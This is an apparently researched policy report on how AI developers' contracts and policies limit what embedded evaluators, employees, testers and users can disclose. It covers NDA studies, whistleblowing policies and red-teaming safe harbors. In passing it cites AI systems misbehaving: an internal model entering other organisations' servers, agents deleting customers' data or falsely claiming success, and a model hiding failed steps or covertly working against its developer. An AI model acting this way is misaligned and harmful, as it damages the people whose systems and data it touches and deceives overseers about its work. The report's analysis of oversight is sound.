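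Two people familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that as late as 5 October both companies wanted strict editorial control. One person said that by 8 October the talks between Anthropic and some evaluators appeared to have moved on from that demand. Reuters did not name these sources, and the evidence for the change is weaker than for the original demand.

Reuters also saw a contract that barred an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. The effect of such a clause depends on how the contract defines confidential information. If the definition covers only matters like model architecture, the developer can protect its designs and the evaluator can publish most of its findings. Under a definition like the one in OpenAI's 2025 excerpts, the evaluator would need the developer's consent to publish any result from an unreleased model.

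Anthropic replied that the account did not accurately characterise all of its discussions, but did not fully deny it. It said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, conclusions and publications, but that with new firms it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports while those firms learned how its models operate. Inexperience is a good reason for a company to comment on a draft, since a newcomer may misread a log, but a weak reason for a right of approval, because the evaluator could consider the comments and make its own corrections.

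OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions. The contract excerpts it published in 2025 required written approval before any publication, so either its policy had changed or it had been applying those contracts more leniently than they were written.

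### Faculty and the researchers' letter

On 18 September, Anthropic announced a partnership with its first embedded evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, whose AI business Faculty would lead the work. Each company expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledged that many details were still undecided and that there were no standards for how embedded evaluators should report what they find.

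It is unclear whether Anthropic would treat Faculty as a new evaluator, whose reports it may approve, or as an established one. According to Accenture, Faculty has tested models for some of the world's leading AI laboratories, which might make a long trial period unnecessary. Marc Warner, Faculty's chief executive, told Reuters that evaluators are useful only if people can trust what they report, but he did not describe any right to publish.

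The same day, more than 100 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, published a letter on what embedded evaluators need to be independent. AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* lists some of the letter's minimum conditions: AI companies should not own or govern an evaluator, have other significant business with it, or make any payment depend on its findings. The researchers also asked for broad access, independent control of findings and protection from retaliation. More than 200 researchers had signed the letter by mid-October.

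Accenture may not meet the condition on other business. NPR points out that the firm also helps Anthropic promote its tools to businesses, and that neither company's press release addressed the possible conflict. Accenture had revenue of about $70 billion in its 2025 financial year, so this work may be a small part of its income, but a consultant that helps sell a model has a reason to prefer favorable findings about it. Anthropic will also pay for the evaluation directly, though AFP reports that Anthropic wants the money to come from pooled or government sources in the long run. METR, whose staff have worked inside Anthropic since October, covers its own costs.

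### OpenAI's November agreements

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company as saying the programme supports its commitments under the White House Accord, the voluntary pledge that AI executives signed with President Trump in September. The accord calls for independent evaluation but does not specify how to conduct it, so each evaluator had to negotiate its own terms.

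Two of the four described their publication rights in detail. The table draws on Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and on Apollo's statement, quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

| | Apollo Research | Transluce |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Assess whether models could covertly work against their developer, and whether safeguards would detect it | Assess how well OpenAI's own tests detect behaviour such as deception |
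| Length | Four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Redaction | OpenAI may request it for confidential information, including evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI may request it for intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Further limit | Nothing learned from staff conversations unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently | No results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
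| What readers may learn about the limits | How redactions affect the conclusions, and whether OpenAI refused to confirm something | Whether restrictions affected the conclusions, and which requests for access OpenAI refused |

These terms leave the evaluators much freer than the 2025 excerpts did. Transluce says it has editorial control of its report, subject to the restrictions in the table, and it accepts no payment from OpenAI beyond computing costs, equipment and office space. It can appeal a redaction to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company, but nobody outside the two organizations hears the appeal.

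The ban on publishing results about internal models keeps some of the most useful information from the public. Transluce will test at least one internal model but can publish only what it learns about released models. If Transluce found that an internal model tended to probe other organisations' servers, as the one that entered the Medicare portal did, it could tell the committee but not the public.

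Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will share its findings mainly with OpenAI's own researchers, although it will also publish some. Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks much like contract work. He welcomes the overall programme, since nobody forced OpenAI to choose credible evaluators, but argues it falls short of the employee-level access Sam Altman promised in September. Transluce also says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI, reports that METR's assessment will be narrower than METR had proposed, as OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote.

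Restrictions on conversations may matter as much as restrictions on publishing. If an OpenAI employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the evaluators must involve the company before discussing anything of substance, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). An engineer who wanted to warn Apollo privately that managers had ignored a failed test would therefore have to reveal her identity to her employer. OpenAI says the evaluators can ask to speak to people who are not on the list, which helps with interviews they plan but not with an employee who wants to approach them in confidence.

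On 1 October OpenAI said it had fired three researchers for mishandling sensitive information, including in work that involved an outside evaluation organisation. The three published a letter asking the company to protect open discussion of safety. OpenAI replied that it had not fired them for raising concerns and that its investigation had found a significant breach of trust beyond what their letter described, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. Outsiders cannot settle the dispute without knowing what the researchers shared. After the firings, other OpenAI staff may decide it is safer not to talk to evaluators at all.

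### Where secrets and evidence overlap

Developers reasonably worry that embedded staff could take trade secrets to a rival. OpenAI says its assessors may receive source code, training data and access to its engineers, depending on what each evaluation needs. METR has agreed to work with OpenAI while its own employees are embedded at Anthropic. Someone who learned a training method at one company could describe it from memory at the other.

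Editorial control would do little to prevent this, because a leak to a competitor would not normally appear in a published report. Other measures suit the risk better. Reuters reports that the companies discussed barring evaluators from working at two laboratories at once and having staff watch embedded teams. Employees will be less frank, though, in front of a colleague who may report back to their manager. Vetting evaluators beforehand also helps. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* provides for conflict disclosures and cool-off periods, which are presumably intervals before an assessor may work for a competitor.

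The companies also seem to regard the risk as manageable. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* quotes Anthropic as saying that Accenture will do similar work for other developers. Anthropic would be unlikely to agree to that if it expected Accenture to pass its secrets to rivals.

Secrets in the report itself are a harder problem. A person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that what the laboratories consider crucial intellectual property can overlap with information about a model's risk, which leads to arguments and redactions. Apollo will probably face this problem, because one claim it will assess is that training did not encourage models to work against their developer. If it found that OpenAI had accidentally rewarded a model for hiding failed steps, the details of the reward would be valuable to a competitor.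 They would also be the best evidence of the danger, and other developers would need them to check for the same mistake.

In such a case, OpenAI could reasonably withhold the exact method while Apollo published its conclusion and said that some evidence had been withheld. Readers would learn of the danger but would have to trust Apollo's judgement. The overlap therefore gives developers grounds to redact some evidence, but not to decide whether conclusions can be published.

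Many findings reveal no secret of this kind. A report that an agent falsely claimed success in 12 of 100 trials would not help a competitor build a better agent. Transluce's agreement prevents it from publishing even that figure if the model is internal. As with Google's preview terms, the risk of revealing a product OpenAI had not announced would justify only a delay, but Transluce's account of the agreement mentions no end date. Transluce's unredacted findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee, but an organisation like Services Australia, whose server an internal model entered, would not receive them.

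## Studies of whether such clauses silence people

American workers posted more negative reviews of their employers after three states limited what non-disclosure agreements (NDAs) could cover. This is probably the best-measured evidence that such agreements keep people quiet. Other studies suggest that a contract term can change people's behaviour even when no court would enforce it. All of these studies were of workers or tenants, though, and none covered the terms that AI companies set for customers and testers.

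Comparing industries is not enough to show whether NDAs keep people quiet. *Non-Disclosure Agreements and Externalities from Silence* (Sockin, Sojourner and Starr, 2022) found that workers in American industries where NDAs were more common rated their employers higher on the review website Glassdoor. NDAs may have suppressed complaints, or they may be most common in fields like finance, where jobs pay well. To separate these explanations, researchers need to study a change in the rules or run an experiment.

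### Employer reviews in three states

Sockin and his co-authors studied the effects of state laws that restricted employers' use of contracts to hide unlawful conduct at work. California and New Jersey imposed these restrictions in 2019, and Illinois did so in January 2020. California's law was the broadest and applied to agreements that workers had already signed. New Jersey's covered only claims of discrimination, retaliation or harassment. Employers could still protect trade secrets. Because contracts often combine confidentiality and non-disparagement clauses, the researchers count both as NDAs, so their results cannot separate the effects of the two.

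The researchers analysed about 3.7 million Glassdoor reviews written between January 2015 and June 2021. They could not see which reviewers had signed an NDA, so they used data from 33,000 workers to estimate how common NDAs were in each industry. The estimates ranged from 41% of workers in construction to 70% in professional, scientific and technical services.

If reviews of Californian engineering consultancies got worse after January 2019, the cause might be the NDA law or other laws on workplace harassment that California passed at about the same time. Those other laws also applied to industries where NDAs were less common, such as building, so the researchers measured how much further reviews fell in industries where NDAs were common. Consultancies might also have been getting worse across the country, so the researchers measured the same gap in states that had not changed their laws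 and subtracted it from California's. The remainder is their estimate of the NDA law's effect.

In an industry with average NDA use, ratings fell by about 0.16 stars out of five, or 4.7%. One-star reviews became 16% more common and five-star reviews 14.5% less common. Reviewers wrote 8% more about the disadvantages of their jobs, but no more about the advantages. They were also 22% more likely to use words related to harassment or bullying, an increase of about four reviews per thousand.

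Sockin and colleagues think reviews got worse because people described experiences they would previously have kept to themselves. They doubt that workplaces themselves had got worse, since a law that makes misconduct harder to hide should discourage it. Their explanation is supported by a 23% fall, among reviews with three stars or fewer, in the share whose writers hid their job titles. Less fear of retaliation would explain that fall, whereas worse jobs would give workers no obvious reason to identify themselves.

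Publicity is a more serious rival explanation. The laws followed the #MeToo movement, and newspapers in the three states wrote most about NDAs in the year before the laws took effect. When the researchers accounted for two years of this coverage, the estimated fall in ratings shrank by a fifth. They also found a similar but temporary fall after the Harvey Weinstein scandal, more than a year before the first law. Some workers may therefore have spoken up because others were doing so. The pandemic also adds uncertainty, because it began soon after the Illinois law took effect and may have harmed some industries more in these three states than elsewhere.

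The final version of the study, published in 2026, found that ratings fell by about 6% and mentions of harassment rose by 24%, according to *How broad non-disclosure agreements leave job seekers in the dark* (2026), a summary published by the Upjohn Institute, Sojourner's employer. The fall was concentrated among firms that already had low ratings, which widened the gap between good and bad employers. NDAs had apparently made the worst employers look more like the others before the laws changed.

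Glassdoor's reviewers are anonymous, which gives them some protection even if they have signed an NDA, so the effect might be larger where a speaker is easier to identify. But the protection is imperfect, since employers have filed more than 100 lawsuits to make Glassdoor identify reviewers.

### Complaints to agencies and stories in the press

Sockin and colleagues also looked at complaints to two federal agencies. These complaints are closer to incident reports than bad reviews are, because a bad review mainly helps job seekers. Sexual harassment charges filed with the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) rose by 26% after the laws changed. Employers could not lawfully stop workers from filing these charges even before the change, so if the laws caused the rise, they did it by removing workers' fear or confusion about filing.

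The evidence from complaints to government agencies is weaker than the evidence from reviews. The EEOC does not break its figures down by industry, so the researchers could compare only states, and the increase among women was too small to distinguish from chance. Complaints that led to workplace safety inspections rose by an estimated 43%, but that estimate is too imprecise to rule out no change, and the pandemic may have contributed to any rise by giving workers new dangers to complain about.

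Journalists seem to have heard more as well. Holstead, Huang and Pinto (2025), in *Employee Non-Disclosure Agreements and Corporate News*, found that press coverage of companies increased after state laws weakened NDAs about misconduct. The extra articles were mostly about legal issues and corporate social responsibility, and coverage became more negative. The increase was mostly among well-known companies with large workforces. If the same is true of AI, lifting a restriction might produce more stories about Google than about a start-up with 40 employees, even if the start-up's product is more dangerous.

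People who keep quiet in public may still talk in private. *Non Disclosure Agreement and the Market for Talent* points out that employees probably still share what they know by word of mouth. A hospital manager who has signed a confidentiality clause might warn a friend at another hospital about a faulty transcription tool, but her warning would not help a regulator or hospitals where she knows nobody.

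A policy brief from Stanford's Deborah L. Rhode Center on the Legal Profession (2026) describes interview research on California's STAND Act, which restricted secret settlements in cases of sexual assault and harassment. The researchers found that forced silence could leave survivors isolated, afraid of enforcement and struggling to find work, and that the act had not caused the dramatic harms its critics predicted. Most AI incidents are far less personal than an assault, so customers who agree to confidentiality would seldom suffer in the same way.

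### Terms that a court would not enforce

Someone who believes a void clause is valid has the same reason to obey it as someone bound by a valid one. Furth-Matzkin (2019), in *The Harmful Effects of Unenforceable Contract Terms*, tested this on 397 people in Massachusetts, who imagined they were renting an apartment in Boston. Each read and signed one of three randomly assigned leases, which differed in a single term. One made the landlord liable for damage caused by his own negligence, another denied that liability, and the third did not mention it. The denial is void under Massachusetts law.

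The participants then read that they had told the landlord about a leaking roof and that two months later rain had come through it and ruined their television. Repairing the television would cost $200 and replacing it $400. Those who had signed the lease with the void term were about eight times more likely to bear the cost themselves than those whose lease stated the landlord's liability correctly. They were also more likely to pay than those whose lease did not mention liability.

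The loss of the television in the experiment was hypothetical, and a tenant who had really lost money might argue harder. Furth-Matzkin recruited participants through an online marketplace for small tasks, and fewer than half were renting at the time, though most of the others had rented before. But the situation she described is common. She had earlier found at least one unenforceable clause in 51 of a sample of 70 leases.

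*The Behavioral Effects of (Unenforceable) Contracts* (Starr, Prescott and Bishara, 2020) used a 2014 survey of about 11,500 people in the US labour force to study non-compete clauses, in which employees promise not to join a competitor after they leave. Some states enforce these clauses and others do not. In both groups of states, employees with non-competes changed jobs less often, and were more likely to avoid competitors when they did.

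An earlier draft by the same researchers, *Noncompetes and Employee Mobility* (2018), reported that employees turned down about 40% of the offers they received from competitors at least partly because of their non-compete clauses. The figure was about the same for people without a university degree, who are unlikely to know many trade secrets. Employees' beliefs about enforcement predicted whether they saw their own clause as a barrier, but whether their state enforced non-competes did not. Those who expected their employer to sue and a court to enforce the clause were nearly 60 percentage points more likely to turn down an offer because of it.

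These are correlations, and employers may give non-competes mostly to people who would have stayed anyway. The researchers also relied on employees' own accounts of their reasons. Of those who had ever signed a non-compete, 67% said that none had influenced a decision to stay in a job or leave it.

### Reading the contract and being reminded of it

A clause cannot deter someone who has forgotten it or never knew about it. Research that Furth-Matzkin cites found that only one or two in every thousand people buying software online looked at the licence before buying. Most people who sign up for a chatbot are probably no more careful, so a restriction in its terms may have no effect until a problem prompts them to read it. In her earlier survey, 51% of tenants who had had a problem with their rental said it had led them to check their lease.

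The company can also draw attention to the clause. *Clause and Effect* (Cowgill, Freiberg and Starr, 2026) reports an experiment in which two finance firms made about 14,000 job offers to freelance recruiters. Some contracts had no non-compete, some had one on page seven, and others displayed it prominently. Half of the people who opened a contract with the clause on page seven spent 2.6 seconds or less on that page.

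When the job ended, the first firm sent its workers a reminder of their obligations. Before the reminder, the researchers detected no effect of the non-compete on whether people worked for the second firm, a competitor. Afterwards, workers with a prominent clause were 36% less likely to work for it than workers without one, and those with a clause on page seven were 52% less likely. The clause also deterred workers in states that would not enforce it. The firms had agreed never to enforce any of the contracts, so workers who gave up the second job because of the clause were in no danger of being sued.

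Every contract in the experiment also contained an NDA, so the experiment can't show the effect of an NDA alone. It is still relevant to companies' argument that they need broad restrictions to keep their secrets, because workers without a non-compete leaked no more of the first firm's confidential material than workers with one.

Similarly, in the 2014 survey, employees whose employer had reminded them of their non-compete were 39 percentage points more likely to turn down a competitor's offer because of it. When Starr and colleagues accounted for these reminders, employees' beliefs about lawsuits mattered much less. The survey alone would not prove that reminders cause the difference, because employers may mostly remind the people they most want to keep, but the experiment makes a causal effect more plausible.

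For AI companies, these results suggest that a letter may matter more than the contract. OpenAI's departing employees received letters about the units they could lose. The insurance broker's clerk has never read the preview terms that her manager accepted. If the developer thanks her for her report and adds that the preview terms still apply, she may be hearing of them for the first time. The reminder may be routine, but she could easily take it as a warning not to write to anyone else.

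### Whether it helps to tell people their rights

If people obey void clauses because they misunderstand the law, telling them what the law says should help. In a second experiment, Furth-Matzkin found that a void term made tenants less likely to search online for their rights. Even when they did search, the term still distorted their view of the law. In a third experiment, giving tenants accurate information about their rights significantly reduced the term's effect, but she cautions that people have trouble absorbing legal notices in real life.

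Prescott and Starr (2024), in *Subjective Beliefs about Contract Enforceability*, had a less encouraging result: employees tend to believe that even clearly unenforceable non-competes are binding. When the researchers told them the law, employees changed their beliefs and what they expected to do, but the clause still seemed to influence whether they would take a new job. That may be sensible, since a lawsuit is expensive and stressful even for a defendant who wins, and some people feel bound by a promise even if a court would not enforce it.

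These results cast some doubt on remedies that leave the wording in place, such as Google's promise not to hold people who leave DeepMind to its lifetime ban on criticism, or the yearly letters about gag clauses in health-record software contracts. Starr and colleagues concluded in their 2018 draft that lawmakers who want employees to move more freely should reduce the use of non-competes, since limiting enforcement appears to do little.

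An individual release may work better than general information. In the last phase of the finance experiment, the first firm released some workers from their non-competes several months early. Those workers were 20% more likely to apply for a job with a competitor than workers still waiting for release. If workers believe it, a release from the company removes their fear of a lawsuit as well as their doubt about the law.

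### Evidence from inside AI companies

The figures for AI companies' own staff are much rougher. The online appeal *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* compiled an incomplete list of former OpenAI employees and concluded that more than 500 might have signed the company's exit agreement. Only five had publicly reported their release. Some of the others may never have signed, so their number doesn't show how many critics were silenced. The appeal also notes that the agreement set no limit on damages, so a former employee who wrote a critical blog post could in principle have owed more than she owned.

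A survey can ask people whether they fear reprisal, but those who fear it most have the most reason not to answer. Suppose 100 of a laboratory's 1,000 employees answer a survey, and 40 of them say they would be afraid to report a danger. The survey result would be 40%, but the true figure could be anywhere from 4%, if none of the other 900 were afraid, to 94%, if all of them were. How the organisers find respondents also matters, because employees who hear about a survey from a whistleblower charity probably differ from those who hear about it from the personnel department.

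Outside researchers have described similar fears. In a 2024 proposal for a safe harbor, Longpre and colleagues mention researchers who worried about losing their accounts or facing legal action. These reports make it plausible that developers' terms deter some testing, but they don't show how many projects people abandoned or what those projects would have found.

### The same count, very different numbers of incidents

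Public incident databases don't solve these problems, although a fall in reports could be a sign of silence. The AI Incident Database prefers press reports and official documents to users' own posts, so a press article in it may have begun with a customer's complaint, as the coverage of the PocketOS deletion did. Even an exact figure for the share of sources that come from the press would partly reflect this preference, and could not be used to work out how many incidents users had noticed first, let alone how many they had noticed and kept to themselves.

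As an invented example, suppose a database records 60 cases in a year of AI agents deleting customers' data. Customers notice half of all such deletions, and the database picks up 30% of the cases they describe publicly. The number of deletions those 60 entries represent then depends on how many of the customers who notice a deletion describe it publicly. If 40% do, the database captures 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.3, or 6%, of all deletions, so the 60 entries represent 1,000 deletions.

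| Customers who talk publicly after noticing a deletion | Share of deletions recorded | Entries in the database | Actual deletions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 6% | 60 | 1,000 |
| 20% | 3% | 60 | 2,000 |
| 4% | 0.6% | 60 | 10,000 |

If stricter terms halved the share of customers who talked while the number of deletions doubled, the database would show no change. Conversely, a developer that lifted a ban on disclosure might see its entries double without its product getting worse, much as Glassdoor ratings fell in California although workplaces there had probably not deteriorated. Comparisons between companies have the same weakness, because the developer with the strictest terms may look the safest.

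Researchers in other fields sometimes estimate missing cases by comparing two lists. Suppose one database contains 60 deletions and a second contains 40, with 24 appearing in both. The second database then includes 24 of the first one's 60 cases, or 40%. If it includes 40% of all deletions, there were 100 in total. This method works only if every deletion has some chance of appearing on each list, and if appearing on one does not make it more likely to appear on the other. Preview testers who obey a ban on disclosing output would not report deletions to either database, so the estimate of 100 would look precise but leave out the cases hidden by the ban.

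### How far the results apply to people who use AI

An AI company's employees are the closest match for the Glassdoor reviewers, since they sign similar contracts and also depend on their employer for a salary. But the state laws concerned unlawful treatment of workers, which the people affected have a strong personal reason to expose. An engineer who thinks a model needs more testing may have no such grievance, and her report is more likely to contain confidential details. The effect is probably in the same direction, but we cannot use a 5% fall in employer ratings to estimate how many safety reports are missing.

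Consumers have more in common with Furth-Matzkin's tenants. Both accept standard terms they did not write, rarely have a lawyer, and may consult the contract only after something has gone wrong. But the tenants were deciding whether to claim up to $400 for themselves, while someone who reports a chatbot's dangerous advice usually gains nothing, so a smaller worry might stop them. However, a confidentiality clause cannot deter the many consumers who will post a screenshot without having read the terms.

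Business customers are even less like any of these groups. A bank has lawyers who can tell a void clause from a valid one, which should make mistaken beliefs about the law less common. But its lawyers can't guarantee that the developer will keep supplying a customer that criticises it. Preview testers also worry about losing access. Tesla's early testers posted unflattering videos despite their agreement but mostly avoided journalists, so the same restriction can work on one kind of speech and fail on another, a difference that an average across all reports would hide.

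None of these studies directly measures the effect of AI user terms. Google has exempted some of its preview models, but not others, from its ban on disclosing output. A researcher could try to measure the ban's effect by counting the transcripts of faulty answers that users published before and after each exemption, and comparing these counts with those for models still under the ban. The main difficulty is that Google lifted its ban on commercial use at the same time, which probably brought in more users and therefore more complaints.

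A developer could run a cleaner test by following the finance experiment. It would tell a randomly chosen half of its preview testers, in plain words, that they may report safety problems to a regulator or a public database. If those testers sent in more reports than the rest, the difference would directly measure how many reports the ordinary terms had deterred.

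## Proposed exceptions for safety reporting

Most proposals for a safety exception protect either a developer's staff or researchers who deliberately look for flaws. In March 2024 a group of researchers asked AI companies not to sue or suspend people who test their models in good faith. That June, current and former employees asked the companies to let staff warn the public about risks. Companies have since accepted parts of both ideas. Neither proposal covers someone who accidentally finds a fault while trying an unreleased product, so the terms for such previews would need their own exception.

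### The "Right to Warn" letter

The demands in *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) appeared on 4 June, less than three weeks after the first press report on OpenAI's exit agreement. Eleven of the 13 signatories were current or former OpenAI employees, and all four current employees signed anonymously.

The signatories argued that broad confidentiality agreements let staff raise concerns only with "the very companies that may be failing to address these issues". They added that ordinary whistleblower laws focus on illegal conduct, while many AI risks are not yet regulated. They asked companies to accept four principles:

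1. The company will not make or enforce agreements that ban criticism about risks, or retaliate by withholding vested benefits.
2. It will help set up a verifiably anonymous way for current and former employees to take concerns to the board, regulators and an independent organisation with relevant expertise.
3. It will let them raise concerns with those bodies and with the public, as long as they protect trade secrets and other intellectual property.
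4. It will not retaliate against those who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

A signatory's definitions help to separate the third principle from the fourth. In *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*, Saunders defines trade secrets and intellectual property as information about how a system works internally that another organisation could use to copy it, reducing the company's competitive advantage. He defines confidential information as anything nonpublic, including internal discussions and details of safety systems that give no competitive advantage. An email in which a manager cancels a safety test would be confidential but not a trade secret. Under the fourth principle, an engineer would first send the email through the anonymous process and could publish it only if that failed. If her company had no adequate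 process, she could publish it straight away.

This narrow definition addresses much of the objection that a right to warn would expose trade secrets. But Saunders counts trade secrets as a type of confidential information, and the fourth principle doesn't protect them separately. An employee could argue that the principle lets her publish a training method after other ways of raising her concern have failed. Under the letter, people need only avoid releasing confidential information "unnecessarily".

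The letter also names no one to settle disputes. A company could insist that its process was adequate and that the engineer gave up on it too soon, and she might not learn that it disagreed with her until it fired her. The principles set no deadline after which a process counts as failed, whereas EU whistleblower law normally gives an authority three months. They do not require her to have reasonable grounds for her concern, so they offer companies little protection against false reports. They cover only current and former employees.

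### OpenAI's policy on raising concerns

OpenAI published a three-page whistleblowing policy in October 2024 and replaced it with a 13-page one in January 2026. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) is a nonprofit that supports insiders who want to raise concerns. Its *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) calls the new policy the most comprehensive from any frontier AI company.

OpenAI's (2026) policy lets personnel report any good-faith concern that the company's technology could harm customers, other people or society, even if nobody has broken the law. "Good faith" means a reasonable belief, and the policy does not protect statements the person knows are false or misleading. Personnel do not include customers, but they do include interns, agency workers and "anyone else providing services to OpenAI", which could cover a paid outside evaluator.

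OpenAI staff may report to an outside authority without telling the company first. This addresses the most serious allegation in the 2024 complaint to the SEC, that employees needed the company's consent to do so. OpenAI said at the time that it had never tried to bar such reports, according to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*.

OpenAI's list of authorities consists of regulators, law enforcement agencies and legislatures, and omits journalists, incident databases and independent safety organisations. The policy treats leaks to the media as misconduct. In a post introducing the policy, OpenAI (2026) said that current and former staff still may not reveal trade secrets, except in protected disclosures, and cited the technology's importance to US national security.

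Transformer reports that executives fear giving staff "carte blanche to release trade secrets under the guise of whistleblowing". Limiting who can receive reports largely addresses that fear, since an agency can read a secret without publishing it. But an engineer worried about a danger that breaks no law may find no agency with the power to act, and the policy gives her no protected way to tell the public. An appendix for the EU acknowledges that EU law may protect public disclosure in limited circumstances.

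The policy also sets looser requirements for handling safety concerns than for handling misconduct reports. OpenAI aims to acknowledge a misconduct report within two business days and, barring extenuating circumstances, to give an update within 30 days, but it sets neither deadline for safety concerns. For these, the compliance team checks whether the right people are making the decision with enough information, which the policy distinguishes from a formal investigation. If an engineer warned that a model deletes files, and the responsible executives had knowingly launched it with that problem, the team could close the matter without deciding whether the launch was safe.

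AIWI found that OpenAI had at least partly met eight of its 13 recommendations, but it could not find any way to appeal against an outcome. It also doubted that staff could enforce the promise not to retaliate, because American employers can usually dismiss people at will. AIWI cites research that people who reported internally account for more than 90% of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws. This is a reason not to make internal reporting compulsory, though it does not prove that internal reporting is riskier than reporting externally, since most people may report internally first.

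The limit on recipients mattered for the three safety researchers OpenAI fired in October 2026. Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'* cites a Wall Street Journal report that the company accused them of sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. One of the three, Mikita Balesni, wrote that OpenAI had told him he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations", but he denied ever sharing its intellectual property, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Financial Express reports that OpenAI replied that many of its researchers already work productively with such organisations.

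The letter's third principle would have let the researchers discuss risks with an independent expert organisation if they protected trade secrets. OpenAI's policy contains no such right. OpenAI has not disclosed what the researchers shared, so it is unclear whether the principle would have protected them. Balesni invited the company to state its specific concerns and predicted that it would not. A neutral reviewer could have examined the evidence without making it public, but neither the letter nor the policy provides for one.

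### Anthropic's pledge and the policies of other companies

In 2024 Anthropic promised not to enforce old non-disparagement clauses against people with safety concerns. The July 2026 edition of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which describes how the company manages catastrophic risks, contains a similar pledge for contracts with employees, former employees and job candidates. These contracts may still include a non-disparagement clause, but it must not stop anyone from raising safety concerns or revealing that the clause exists.

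On paper, Anthropic has kept its promise and met most of the letter's first principle, but the pledge does not cover confidentiality clauses. A former employee can say publicly that she considers Anthropic's safety tests inadequate, but she may not be free to publish the results behind that view. Readers would have to take her word for it, and Anthropic could dismiss the criticism as uninformed.

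A policy is also easier to change than a signed contract. Anthropic issued five editions of this policy between February and July 2026. Its board approves changes, and the company must publish each new edition by the day it takes effect, so staff would at least know if the company removed the pledge. A former employee would be safer if the exemption were written into her agreement.

Anthropic also lets staff report breaches of the policy anonymously and promises to protect them from retaliation. They can choose between several recipients, including an executive who does not report to the officer in charge of the policy. Anthropic must promptly tell its board if it substantiates a report that involves a serious safety risk, but it may decide whether to tell the public. AIWI points out that Anthropic's published rules are explicitly not a complete whistleblowing policy, because unpublished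 policies cover other misconduct. As of January 2026, xAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had not published any whistleblowing policy, according to AIWI.

### Safe harbors for people who test models

For researchers outside the company, the terms of use may forbid the test itself. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) proposed two promises to address this in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*.

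The first promise is a legal safe harbor, under which the company would not sue or threaten anyone who does good-faith research and follows its rules for reporting flaws. It would waive the terms of use that forbid the research and treat the researcher as authorised under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking. It would also give up claims under the copyright law that prohibits breaking digital locks. Researchers have reason to worry about such claims, because OpenAI tried to have a copyright lawsuit by The New York Times dismissed by alleging that the newspaper's research into its model amounted to hacking.

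The second is a technical safe harbor, which protects the researcher's account. Even without suing, a company can end a project by suspending the account, which researchers often need for other work too. Longpre and colleagues therefore propose that companies make reasonable efforts not to penalise good-faith research, offer a transparent appeal and restore accounts they suspended by mistake.

In return, researchers would have to test only the systems the company lists, avoid damaging data or disrupting services, and report flaws promptly. If a test exposed someone else's data, they would have to stop, report the exposure at once and delete their copies. They would have to keep the details of a flaw confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days, or longer if the law forbids releasing them.

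The most important condition is that the company should not have the final say on whether a researcher acted in good faith. When Longpre and colleagues compared seven companies in early 2024, Meta and Anthropic reserved "final and sole discretion" to decide this. A promise to protect good-faith research on those terms gives little protection to a researcher whose findings embarrass the company. Under the proposal, a researcher could justify her conduct in court afterwards, and ideally an independent reviewer would hear appeals over account suspensions.

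| Company | Safe harbor found in early 2024 | Appeal against suspension | Suspensions of public-interest researchers known to the authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Security research and, from January 2024, academic research on model safety | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic | Security research, at its sole discretion | None found | Yes |
| Meta | Security research, at its sole discretion | None found | None mentioned |
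| Cohere | Stress tests allowed if the tester reports harmful output immediately | None found | None mentioned |
| Google | None | None found | None mentioned |
| Inflection | None | Yes | Yes |
| Midjourney | None | Yes | Yes, the most of any company |

OpenAI extended its safe harbor to safety research after reading an early draft of the proposal, though the proposal describes the safe harbor's scope as still unclear. The company's business terms of May 2025 contain no such exception, so a business customer wanting to test safeguards would need to check that the separate safe harbor covered it.

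The paper outlines an appeals process in which researchers register their plans in advance. If the company's monitoring flags an account, staff would look for a registration and check whether the prompts fit the stated topic and whether the researcher belongs to a recognised institution. An impartial reviewer would ideally decide an appeal within a fixed time, such as 30 days. The checks should make it harder for a criminal to pose as a researcher, but they favour people affiliated with a university. Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who had shown that its image generator reproduced copyrighted work. The process is partly designed to prevent such suspensions, but he might fail its affiliation check.

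Longpre and colleagues acknowledge other limits to their proposal. A company can waive its own civil claims, but it cannot protect anyone from criminal prosecution, such as for generating illegal images during a test. It also cannot waive another company's rights, so if a researcher tricks an AI agent into entering a stranger's server, the server's owner may still sue. The proposal covers released products and would not help someone who accidentally found a fault in a confidential preview and wanted to describe it.

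### Flaw reports and embargoes

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025) proposed standard flaw reports and coordinated disclosure. With a standard form, every reporter gives the same basic facts, such as what the user asked the system to do and what it did, so recipients can compare reports. In coordinated disclosure, the reporter warns the affected developers privately and gives them time to respond before publishing. The FLARE-AI form makes this private warning easier by sending one report to several recipients.

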